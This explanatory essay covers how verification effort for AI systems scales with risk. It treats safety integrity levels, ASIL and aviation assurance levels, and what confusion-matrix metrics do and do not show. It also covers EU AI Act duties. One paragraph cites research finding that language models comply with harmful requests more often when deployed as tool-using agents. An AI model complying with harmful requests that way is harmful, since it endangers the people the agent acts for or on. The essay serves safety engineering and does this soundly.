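# Choosing verification methods for an AI system by its level of risk, and what accuracy metrics can and cannot show

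## Risk, verification and the confusion matrix: the basic ideas

Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements. An AI system that looks for tumours in scans or helps to steer a car could hurt someone, and the effort spent verifying such a system should grow with the harm it could do. A tool that sorts holiday photographs needs very little checking, while a braking system needs a great deal, including an analysis of what could go wrong, tests on recorded data and on the complete machine, and some scrutiny of how the developers worked.

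AI complicates this old practice because much of it now relies on learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The people who build these models mostly describe their quality with a metric, a number such as accuracy that they compute from counts of right and wrong answers. Safety engineers instead start with the possible harm and work out what evidence they would need. Anyone combining the two approaches has to decide what evidence a given risk calls for and what a metric contributes to that evidence.

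### Harm, hazard and risk

Most safety standards share the vocabulary set out in *Safety aspects* (2014), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote as a guide for people who draft such standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For an AI system, it helps to think of a hazard as a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a warning light failing to come on when it should. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes much the same distinction, using "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers.

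Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break the likelihood down further. If a robot arm in a factory sometimes swings without warning, the chance that it injures somebody depends on how often people stand within its reach, how often it swings, and whether they can get out of the way in time. A measured error rate for the arm's software would help an engineer estimate how often it swings, but not who stands nearby or how badly a blow would hurt them. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, applies the same definition of risk to a nuclear meltdown, which is very rare and catastrophic, and a car crash, which is far more common and does moderate damage.

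ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. In everyday speech "safe" suggests protection from every hazard, which they call a misunderstanding. Since every product carries some risk, they advise drafters to avoid the word "safe" where it adds nothing. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example, because a reader could take the latter as a guarantee. Commercial flying illustrates how low a tolerable risk can be without being zero. The fatality risk for jet aircraft in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies note that at that rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

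How much risk is tolerable depends on the context and on what a society currently accepts. The National Academies give the example of an aircraft whose tolerable risk differs depending on whether it carries passengers or soldiers. They also point out that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any airline passenger would now. Even a good test can only help to estimate a risk, and people have to decide how much is too much. The National Academies describe this as a decision for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to make together.

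Car makers express the same idea as the absence of unreasonable risk, and they divide the work between two standards. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, deals with hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards from systems that work as designed. BSI's *Safety of the intended functionality* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, gives that standard's aim as "absence of unreasonable risk" from hazards due to insufficient functions or foreseeable misuse. This second kind of hazard is probably more important for learned models. A camera-based detector can miss a pedestrian in low sun, even when its hardware and code work as intended, because it is not good enough at detecting people in that light.

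### The model and the system around it

The model can be a small part of a system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), for example, examines an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. The system's main job is to warn the crew when the aircraft comes close to a restricted area, which the airport marks with No Entry signs.

A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and software turns the video into a sequence of images. A neural network, the learned model, reports for each image whether it contains a sign. More software then looks at a run of twelve of these reports and confirms a sign if enough of them are detections, in whatever order they came. A controller receives the confirmation and passes an alert to the flight warning system. Finally the pilot has to notice the alert and brake. (The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that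 function aside.)

The model is only the mathematical function that takes in an image and returns an answer. Pai groups the model with the hardware it runs on and the software immediately before and after it, and treats that group as one component. The system also includes the camera, the controller, the crew and the procedures the crew follow. These boundaries are partly the engineers' choice. An earlier study of the same braking system placed the twelve-image confirmation step in the controller, outside the learned component. A claim such as "the detector misses one sign in five" is therefore hard to interpret until the reader knows whether it refers to single images or to confirmed signs, because the two rates can be very different.

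People count as parts of a system because they can both prevent harm and cause it. A passenger can block a sensor by accident, as the National Academies observe, and an operator can lose track of the situation and take the wrong action.

The distinction also holds for software that doesn't control machinery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, discusses AI agents, which are language models given tools so that they can act. A language model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. A developer who has tested the chatbot thoroughly has therefore not yet tested the agent, whose safety also depends on the prompts, tools and environment the developer gives it.

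### Verification, validation and evaluation

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that those requirements suit the intended use. Casper and Mindermann use the words this way, as engineers long have.

The braking system makes the difference concrete. One of its requirements is that the system should be able to detect a No Entry sign from 85 metres away. To verify this, engineers could drive an aircraft towards signs and record the distance at which the detections begin. To validate it, they have to ask whether 85 metres is the right number, and for that they need facts about aircraft and pilots. Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.43 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The distance that the aircraft needs is then

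15.43 × 3 + 15.43² / (2 × 6) ≈ 46 + 20 = 66 metres.

That leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second at full speed, for the network to process its images and the alert to go out. On these figures, the requirement looks sound only if the pilot reacts within three seconds and the aircraft can brake at its maximum rate.

Evaluation is the broadest of the terms. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, uses it for any documented way of determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many methods for carrying them out, as are interviews with users. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use and its context. A company that sells a model to customers it knows little about can verify the model against a specification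 but is poorly placed to validate it. The customers know the use but lack the developer's insight into the model. This division of knowledge causes some of the problems with AI testing, and better test methods alone will not fix them.

Other sources use "verification" and "validation" differently. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, connects verification with the design of a model and validation with evaluating it before deployment. Machine-learning practitioners usually use "validation set" to mean data that they hold back for tuning a model during development. The definitions are still unsettled in standards work too. When the US agency NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it listed the definitions of testing,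 evaluation, verification and validation first among the topics on which it wanted comments.

### Test sets, thresholds and the confusion matrix

If a conventional program for sorting numbers puts two of them in the wrong order, it has a bug, and a programmer can look for the faulty line. Levene and colleagues contrast this with learned models, for which accuracy means the proportion of correct decisions, and not every decision has to be correct. This is because a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model to reduce its errors on the training data, but doesn't necessarily eliminate them. The National Academies point out that these errors rarely reach zero, and that even a model with no errors on its training data may make errors on new images.

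Developers therefore have to measure how often a model is wrong. They do this with a test set, a collection of examples that they kept out of training and for which they know, or believe they know, the right answers. Keeping these examples out of training is essential because a model can do well on examples it was trained on and badly on everything else. In engineering, testing also includes other checks, such as sending a system many queries at once to see how it performs under load.

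Many models do not return a plain yes or no. For each case they produce a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. With a lower threshold the model flags more cases, so it tends to catch more of the real ones and to raise more false alarms. A higher threshold does the reverse. (The number of detections that the braking system needs among its twelve images is a separate setting. It applies to a run of answers, after the score threshold has already turned each score into a yes or a no.)

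Once the threshold is set, every case in the test set falls into one of four groups, and a confusion matrix is a table that counts the cases in each group. In an invented example, developers run a sign detector on 1,000 images, of which 100 show a No Entry sign and 900 do not.

| | Model flags a sign | Model does not flag a sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign present (100)** | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
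| **No sign present (900)** | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives |

The true positives are signs that the model found, and the false negatives are signs that it missed. The false positives are false alarms. The true negatives are images without a sign that the model rightly left alone. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model got right:

(80 + 810) / 1,000 = 0.890.

Accuracy gives misses and false alarms the same weight, though safety engineers seldom consider them equally serious. Other metrics separate the two, such as recall, which reflects misses, and precision, which reflects false alarms. All of these metrics describe one model at one threshold on one test set, so developers have to recalculate them if they change any of the three.

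### From an output to a harm

Suppose one of the 20 misses happened on a real taxiway, in the seventh of twelve consecutive images. If the network detected the sign in enough of the other eleven, the software would still confirm it and alert the crew. If the network missed the sign in all twelve, there would be no alert, but the pilot would still be looking out of the window. Pai treats the pilot's lookout as the primary barrier and the braking system as an extra layer for a distracted crew, which is one reason the safety analysis rates loss of the alert as only a minor failure. The missed image would lead to harm only if the crew also overlooked the sign, the aircraft entered the restricted area, and there was something there for it to hit.

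Now suppose that the network detects the sign in every image and the alert sounds while the aircraft is still 85 metres away. The pilot takes five seconds to react instead of three, either because of a radio call or because several false alarms that morning have made them doubt this one. At 30 knots the aircraft covers 77 metres in that time and another 20 while it brakes, so it stops 12 metres beyond the sign, perhaps in the path of another vehicle. A confusion matrix for those twelve images would still contain twelve true positives, giving an accuracy of 1.

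## Analysing the hazards and setting the risk level

Engineers begin a risk analysis with the job a system will do and the people it could hurt, before considering the model inside it. According to the National Academies, engineers working on safety-critical systems usually identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, choose safeguards, and then write them down as testable requirements. Each hazard's rating determines how rigorous the later evidence must be. A rating that is too low is hard to notice afterwards because nobody collects the evidence that would have exposed it.

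### From the use to a list of hazards

The analysts first describe how the system will be used and its operating domain, the conditions in which it has to work. Makers of automated cars already do this, and Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that developers of other AI systems do the same. Her description has five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could occur (such as a sensor or the training data), protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. Engineers can learn little about city streets in the rain from an analysis of motorway driving in clear weather, so a vague description weakens the rest of the analysis.

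Khlaaf has the analysts list hazards by working through the combinations of these headings, including those that look harmless, and asking what could go wrong in each. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier is more likely to miss cancers in people with darker skin because its training data included too few such people. In another, a calculation in a self-driving car's planning software produces an error value instead of a speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control. In a third, a worker who labels training data is harmed by having to read hateful text all day. Testing the finished model could reveal the first hazard if the test set included enough people with darker skin, but it could not reveal the other two.

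A system can do what its designers wanted and still create hazards. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for equating safety with a system meeting its intent, and gives the example of an automated car that has to get into the right lane for a turn. The car could do that and still force a cyclist to swerve. A separate safety requirement therefore forbids it to cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

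The analysts then trace how an error could lead to each hazard. For example, a factory robot might have a camera-based guard that stops it when somebody steps within its reach. Working forwards, the analysts might suppose that the guard's neural network misses a person in dark overalls, so the arm keeps moving and could strike the person before they leave. Failure modes and effects analysis repeats this for every part in turn. Working backwards from an injured worker, as in fault tree analysis, the analysts would find the missed detection again, but also a stuck relay, a misaligned camera, and a way into the cell that the camera doesn't cover. Both directions are useful because an analyst who starts only from the model's errors will miss causes such as the stuck relay.

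### Rating the hazards

Car makers who follow ISO 26262 rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter. E1 covers very rare situations, E2 less than 1% of driving time, E3 between 1% and 10%, and E4 more than 10%. Controllability is whether the driver or somebody else could still avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of drivers could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL, and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

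Loss of braking on all four wheels is a typical ASIL D hazard. The scales don't include how often the brakes fail, because engineers do the analysis before they design the brakes. The engineers assume that the brakes have failed and assess what would happen next.

IEC 61508, the general standard, attaches numbers to its levels. A SIL applies to a safety function, which is a job that the system does to keep a hazard in check. Suppose that somebody steps within reach of the robot arm about once a year, and that without the guard one such visit in 20 would end in a serious injury. That makes one injury every 20 years. If the company and its regulator will tolerate only one in 10,000 years, the guard may fail on at most this share of the occasions when it has to act:

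(1/10,000) ÷ (1/20) = 0.002.

This is the safety target, one failure in 500 demands, and it falls in the band for SIL 2.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, for a function that rarely has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, for one that acts often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
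| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If workers walked into the cell every day instead of once a year, the robot would soon injure someone after the guard stopped working. The engineers would then have to limit guard failures to about one in 10,000 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the same guard would need SIL 3.

In civil aviation, the severity of the outcome fixes both the probability target and the development assurance level. These are the values for large passenger aircraft:

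| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | DAL A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | DAL B |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁵ | DAL C |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | DAL D |
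| No safety effect | none | DAL E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation, which EASA, the European aviation regulator, explains in its guidance AMC 25.1309. Historically there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The drafters then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The sign detector for taxiing aircraft is far from the catastrophic end of the table, since losing its alert counts as minor.

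The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce evidence for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, rather than models that operate machinery. A company first defines the question that the model will help to answer and the model's exact role. The company then rates model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be, however the company reaches it. The two ratings together determine the model risk.

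FDA gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The model's influence is high because it alone would determine who goes home. A wrong choice could leave a participant having the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence is also high, which makes the model risk high. For Drug B, a model uses images to check that each vial contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

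Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* lists this guidance as pending, and no final version seems to have appeared by November 2026. FDA has since suggested a similar scheme for medical devices that use generative AI, in an August 2026 discussion paper, which has even less force than a draft. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the scheme's two axes are how independently the device acts and what happens if somebody relies on a wrong output.

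### Classifying by a list of uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk in the familiar way, but a developer finds a system's risk class by looking up its use rather than by calculating the risk. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and marking exams. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and machinery is also high-risk where product law requires an independent assessment. A system on the list of uses is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

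With a list, a company can usually find its class in an afternoon, and it has less room to argue for a lower one than it would with a set of estimates. The list also covers harms to people's rights, such as an unfair rejection for a job, for which a SIL has no scale. But the same class covers a tool that screens ten applicants for a bakery and one that screens ten million, and a dangerous new use stays off the list until somebody adds it. The European Commission can amend the list, but not quickly. The list replaces only the step of working out a level, and the Act still requires developers of high-risk systems to analyse hazards as part of a risk management process.

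### One classifier in three functions

In the calculated schemes, the level is assigned to a function. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this should also hold for AI. They draw the control system as a black box between the sensors and the machinery. The SIL depends on what happens when the box behaves wrongly and on whether anything else would prevent the harm, so an analyst can set it without knowing whether the box contains relays, ordinary code or a neural network. The contents matter later, when an assessor checks whether the system meets its level.

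Suppose three products each use an image classifier that misses one in 100 of the things it should find. The first product sorts holiday photographs, and a miss leaves a picture of a dog out of the dog album. Nobody gets hurt, so the function needs no SIL.

In the second product, the classifier marks possible tumours on scans for a doctor who also reads every scan. A missed tumour could be fatal. If we borrow FDA's two scales, which it wrote for drug decisions, the consequence is high and the influence fairly low, so the risk is medium. Braband and Schäbe would normally give no SIL to an assistance system that a human can always override. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the product is high-risk because EU law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess diagnostic software of this kind. The three results differ mainly because the schemes differ in how much the doctor's involvement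 lowers the assessed risk.

In the third product, the classifier brakes a driverless car when it detects a pedestrian. Missing one could be fatal (S3), the car spends much of its time among pedestrians (E4), and nobody on board can intervene (C3), so the total is 10, or ASIL D. With an attentive driver at the wheel, engineers might argue for C2 and get ASIL C. They also have to rate the opposite error, in which the car brakes hard on a busy motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there. The equivalent mistake in the photo album only files a picture of a cat with the dogs, but here the driver behind may be unable to stop. Plausible ratings for this error are S2, E4 and C3, which also give ASIL C.

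(Strictly, a classifier that misses pedestrians because it isn't good enough falls under ISO 21448, which assigns no ASIL. The letters here show only how the rating moves with the function.)

The miss rate was one in 100 in every case, so a developer who knows only that number cannot tell which of these levels applies. A company that moves a classifier to another product has to repeat the analysis even if the code stays the same.

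### Risk matrices and misused levels

Many analysts rate hazards on a risk matrix, a grid with bands of frequency along one side and bands of severity along the other. Louis Anthony Cox attacked the practice in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One of his objections is that a matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose that "frequent" means more than 0.1 times a year, that "occasional" means 0.01 to 0.1 times, and that one severity band covers accidents that injure between one and ten people. A hazard that injures one person 0.12 times a year is frequent. A hazard that injures nine people 0.09 times a year is only occasional, so the matrix ranks it lower, yet it injures nearly seven times as many people:

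0.12 × 1 = 0.12 injuries a year, against 0.09 × 9 = 0.81.

Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank risks less reliably than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. That pattern is common in safety work, so the objection matters in practice. The likelihood bands can also be very wide. Khlaaf rates biased output from a language model as an "occasional" hazard, in a band that runs from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

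People usually defend risk matrices by saying that analysts need some answer before good numbers exist, and that filling in a grid at least makes them write down their assumptions. I think this defence holds only when the differences in risk are large.

A coarse risk matrix is enough to show that a braking function needs more evidence than a photo album. Cox gives rules for drawing a matrix so that every risk in its top category is greater than every risk in its bottom one. Ratings are less reliable in the middle categories and near the edges of the bands. An exposure of 11% of driving time instead of 9% moves a hazard up a whole ASIL, so an analyst with a borderline estimate should rate the hazard both ways and keep the stricter result.

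Safety integrity levels can also be misused. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse, and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), Felix Redmill complains that standards bodies define the levels differently. Engineers often equate ASIL D with SIL 3, for example, but ISO 26262 provides no such conversion. A supplier may also advertise "SIL 2 software", which means little until the buyer knows the function and which of its failures are dangerous. A worse mistake is the circular claim that a system has reached SIL 3 because its developers followed the process for SIL 3. Following the process may well make failures rarer, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. Setting a level is still reasonable, provided that the analysts always state it with its function and failure rate.

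### Techniques from hardware

Khlaaf questions whether failure rates make sense for AI at all. Engineers developed failure modes and effects analysis for hardware, whose parts wear out at random and at rates they have measured. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same fault produces the same failure every time the conditions recur, until somebody changes the design. She adds that a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so analysts struggle to estimate the probability of its failures or to say what risk is tolerable. Analysing the parts one by one can also miss harms that arise from how they interact. She recommends starting from frameworks for whole systems, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, and using the hardware techniques only within them.

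Braband and Schäbe take nearly the opposite view of failure rates from Khlaaf. They regard machine learning as a form of statistics and want to count a model's errors among the random failures that a SIL allows. The two positions are partly compatible. A given network may miss the same image every time, but images arrive in an unpredictable order, so its misses can still have a steady frequency. That frequency depends on both the network and its surroundings, so treating it as a failure rate is reasonable only for a well-described operating domain, which is what Khlaaf asks for. It also does not resolve her point about interactions.

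### Counting on a human check

The easiest way to lower a risk rating is to add a human reviewer. In the scan example, the classifier misses one tumour in 100. Suppose that the doctor, reading alone, would miss one in ten. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same tumour only once in 1,000 cases. But faint tumours are hard for both to detect, and a doctor who has just seen the software report no tumour may look less carefully. If the doctor overlooks half of the tumours that the classifier misses, together they miss one in 200, which is five times as many.

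FDA's Drug B has a similar weakness, even though its second check is a measurement. Sampling would probably catch a filling machine that had drifted and was underfilling every vial, but if only one vial in a batch of 10,000 is bad and the manufacturer measures 20, the chance of finding it is 0.2%. For that hazard the model is almost the only safeguard, so its influence looks closer to high than to low.

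Khlaaf objects that developers often put a "human in the loop" without saying what the human is there to do. She draws on a list of nine possible roles, including correcting errors, providing accountability, adding friction and being a "warm body". Only some of these roles would prevent harm. Rules that simply require a human don't settle what that person must do either. In April 2026, FDA told a drug manufacturer that an authorised person must review and clear any output from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of how much review that takes.

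Human checks prevent accidents, so a rating that ignored them would often be far too strict. The controllability scale for cars suggests a fair compromise, because engineers who use it must state a figure, such as 90%, for the share of drivers who could avoid harm. An analyst could likewise require a figure for the share of the classifier's misses that the doctor catches on a normal working day, with the software's answer on the screen. Without such a figure, it is safer to rate the function as if the doctor were not there.

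### Hazards that nobody listed

All of these schemes rate only the hazards on the list. The National Academies warn that safety problems sometimes become apparent only once a system is in use, and that many AI systems work in what they call open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or disease appear even inside the operating domain. A system in such a world has to detect that something is new and respond sensibly. Its developers then have to collect data on the new thing, retrain the model and adjust the controls. Detection is unreliable because a network learns the features that its training task required, so it can fail to distinguish a new object from familiar ones if they differ in some other respect. A detector that checks whether the car is still within its operating domain has the same weakness if it is also a learned model.

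Better analysis can identify more hazards before they cause surprises in use. Khlaaf recommends adding System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts, including parts that work correctly. It might show that a pilot could stop trusting an alert after several false alarms, a hazard that a part-by-part analysis could easily miss. But no method can show that a list of hazards is complete, so analysts have to revisit both the list and the ratings when reports come in from use. Suppose electric scooters were rare in a city when engineers rated the failure to detect one at S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. If the car now spends more than a tenth of its driving time among scooters, exposure rises to E4 and the same hazard is ASIL D.

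## Which methods each risk level requires

When a function's rating rises from ASIL B to ASIL D, as with the scooters, a car's engineers must do more to verify it. ISO 26262 sets out much of that extra work in tables of methods. IEC 61508 has similar tables for general industry, and civil aviation uses a list of objectives called DO-178C. These standards were designed for software that programmers write line by line, and they fit learned models badly. Standards bodies and regulators have spent several years drafting replacements. Some are still unfinished, and aviation regulators do not yet accept learned models at the two strictest levels.

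### Tables of methods and lists of objectives

IEC 61508-3 is the software part of the general standard. Each of its tables lists techniques down the side and the four SILs across the top. A cell contains one of four grades: highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation for or against (–), or positively not recommended (NR). These rows come from three tables in the 2010 edition:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
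|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that run every statement in the code | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests that show the effect of every condition | R | R | R | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

Engineers may skip a highly recommended technique, or use one that the table advises against, if they record their reasons and the safety assessor agrees.

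The last row covers only fault correction, which means that the software works out for itself how to recover after something has gone wrong. People sometimes cite the row more broadly, as a ban on AI in safety functions. But a neural network that detects people near a robot arm isn't correcting faults, and the 2010 tables have no row for it. The IEC has been working on a third edition, so anyone relying on this row should check which edition applies to their project.

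ISO 26262-6, the software part of the car standard, grades its methods in much the same way. As the level rises, stricter methods replace some of the looser ones. Reviewers at ASIL A can walk through the code informally, but from ASIL B upwards the standard highly recommends a formal inspection. It also highly recommends branch tests from ASIL B, but tests of every condition only at ASIL D. The engineers with the scooter hazard would therefore have to add condition tests for any ordinary code in that function or justify leaving them out.

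DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011, works differently. It lists objectives and largely lets developers choose how to meet them. There are 71 objectives at DAL A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. These five concern how thoroughly the tests cover the software:

| Objective | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | Independent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
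| Tests cover the low-level requirements | Independent | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tests run every statement | Independent | Independent | Yes | – |
| Tests give every decision each possible outcome | Independent | Independent | – | – |
| Tests show that each condition affects its decision | Independent | – | – | – |

"Independent" means that someone other than the person who produced the result checks it. High-level requirements describe what the software should do, while low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. The number of objectives drops most between DAL C and DAL D. At DAL D, testers check that the software does what its high-level requirements describe, but they don't have to measure how much of the code their tests ran.

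### Code coverage and learned models

Code coverage is the share of the code that a set of tests runs. Suppose the controller in the taxiing aircraft's braking system has a rule that sounds the alert if a sign is confirmed and the aircraft is moving. One test with both conditions true runs every statement in the rule. A second test with both conditions false produces the decision's other outcome, in which no alert sounds.

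Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". Both tests still give the right answer, so the testers miss the bug. The strictest kind of coverage, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own. The testers would have to try a confirmed sign with the aircraft standing still, and a moving aircraft with no sign. The faulty code wrongly sounds the alert in both cases, so the testers find the bug. For a decision with ten independent conditions, MC/DC needs as few as 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

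Measuring code coverage helps testers find gaps, although full coverage doesn't prove that code is correct. Testers in aviation derive their tests from the requirements and then check which code never ran. Code that didn't run may mean that a test is missing, or that the program contains something that isn't in the requirements. This reasoning works only if engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement.

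Engineers can't point to the numbers inside a neural network that implement a requirement such as detecting a No Entry sign from 85 metres. Test coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. A sign detector that fails in low sun would get the same coverage from one photograph taken at noon as from a million taken at all hours.

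In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues tried to adapt the idea by proposing neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that a test set activates above a chosen level. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher neuron coverage was a poor sign of better testing, because test inputs generated to raise it exposed fewer defects and looked less natural.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describe a problem unrelated to coverage. Developers train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small processor in the aircraft. The conversion can change some of the model's answers, so a good test result for the original model may not apply to the converted one.

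A high accuracy figure can't replace the missing evidence. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that engineers must also find a model's limits, such as rare weather or incomplete sensor data, and show that these limits don't create an unacceptable risk.

In an early study from 2017, Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki checked which of the software methods in the ISO 26262-6 tables would work for a learned component. About 40% would not, often because they assume ordinary source code. The researchers suggested that the standard describe the purpose of each method instead of its details, so that developers could look for an equivalent. Their figure is now mainly of historical interest because they studied the 2011 edition. The 2018 edition kept the tables and added no separate methods for learned models.

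### New documents for industry and cars

ISO and IEC published their first general guidance on this question in January 2024, in technical report TR 5469. It classifies an AI component by what the component does and by how well engineers can verify the technology.

The usage levels run from A to D. Level A covers AI that is part of the safety system during operation, like the neural network in the robot guard. The report divides this level into A1, where the AI can make the decision itself, and A2, where it cannot, as with software that only diagnoses faults. Level B covers AI that engineers use during development. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it. For instance, if a learned planner moves the robot arm erratically, the guard will have to act more often. Level D covers AI that is fully separated from the safety function, such as a network that counts finished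 parts.

Of the three technology classes, class I is the only one that engineers can verify with existing safety standards alone. Class II requires additional methods, which are already known. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A class III network at usage level A1 therefore has no recognised route to approval under the report, but the same network needs no special safety measures at level D.

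This is a useful way to discover that a component is in the wrong place, but it leaves the developer to make the hardest judgement, which is whether the known methods are enough for a given network. Assessors and developers will disagree about that. The report also contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. Its intended successor, the three-part specification TS 22440, is meant to add requirements but was still in draft in 2025.

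ISO/PAS 8800, published for car makers in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. Developers derive safety requirements for the component, set further requirements for the data, and argue from their evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to justify their choice of methods for each case much more than they would with the ASIL tables. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard but has to review within a few years.

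### The duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the same duties to every high-risk system. Article 9 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to manage its risks throughout its life and to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Neither article specifies a method or a minimum score, and whether a recall of 90% is appropriate can depend on the use.

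Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as screening job applicants. An outside body must assess biometric systems unless the provider has followed recognised standards. For medical devices and similar products, the outside body that already assesses the product also assesses the AI.

Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail that the articles lack, but they were late. This was one reason the EU postponed the duties, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The European Parliament voted for the new dates on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the changes took effect in July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

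The July changes also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. The high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to a learned model that shortens waiting times for a lift, but they would apply to one that detects somebody standing between the doors.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act has little direct effect on cars, aircraft and trains, and relies on the laws for each sector to bring in the Act's requirements. Machinery joined this group in July, according to Orrick. Articles 9 and 15 therefore apply directly to the tumour classifier, but the robot guard now falls mainly under machinery law and the pedestrian detector under vehicle law.

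### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA has to bring in the Act's requirements for European aviation, and it proposed a general set of specifications for this in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its replies. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation. The work is based on guidance that EASA issued in March 2024, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

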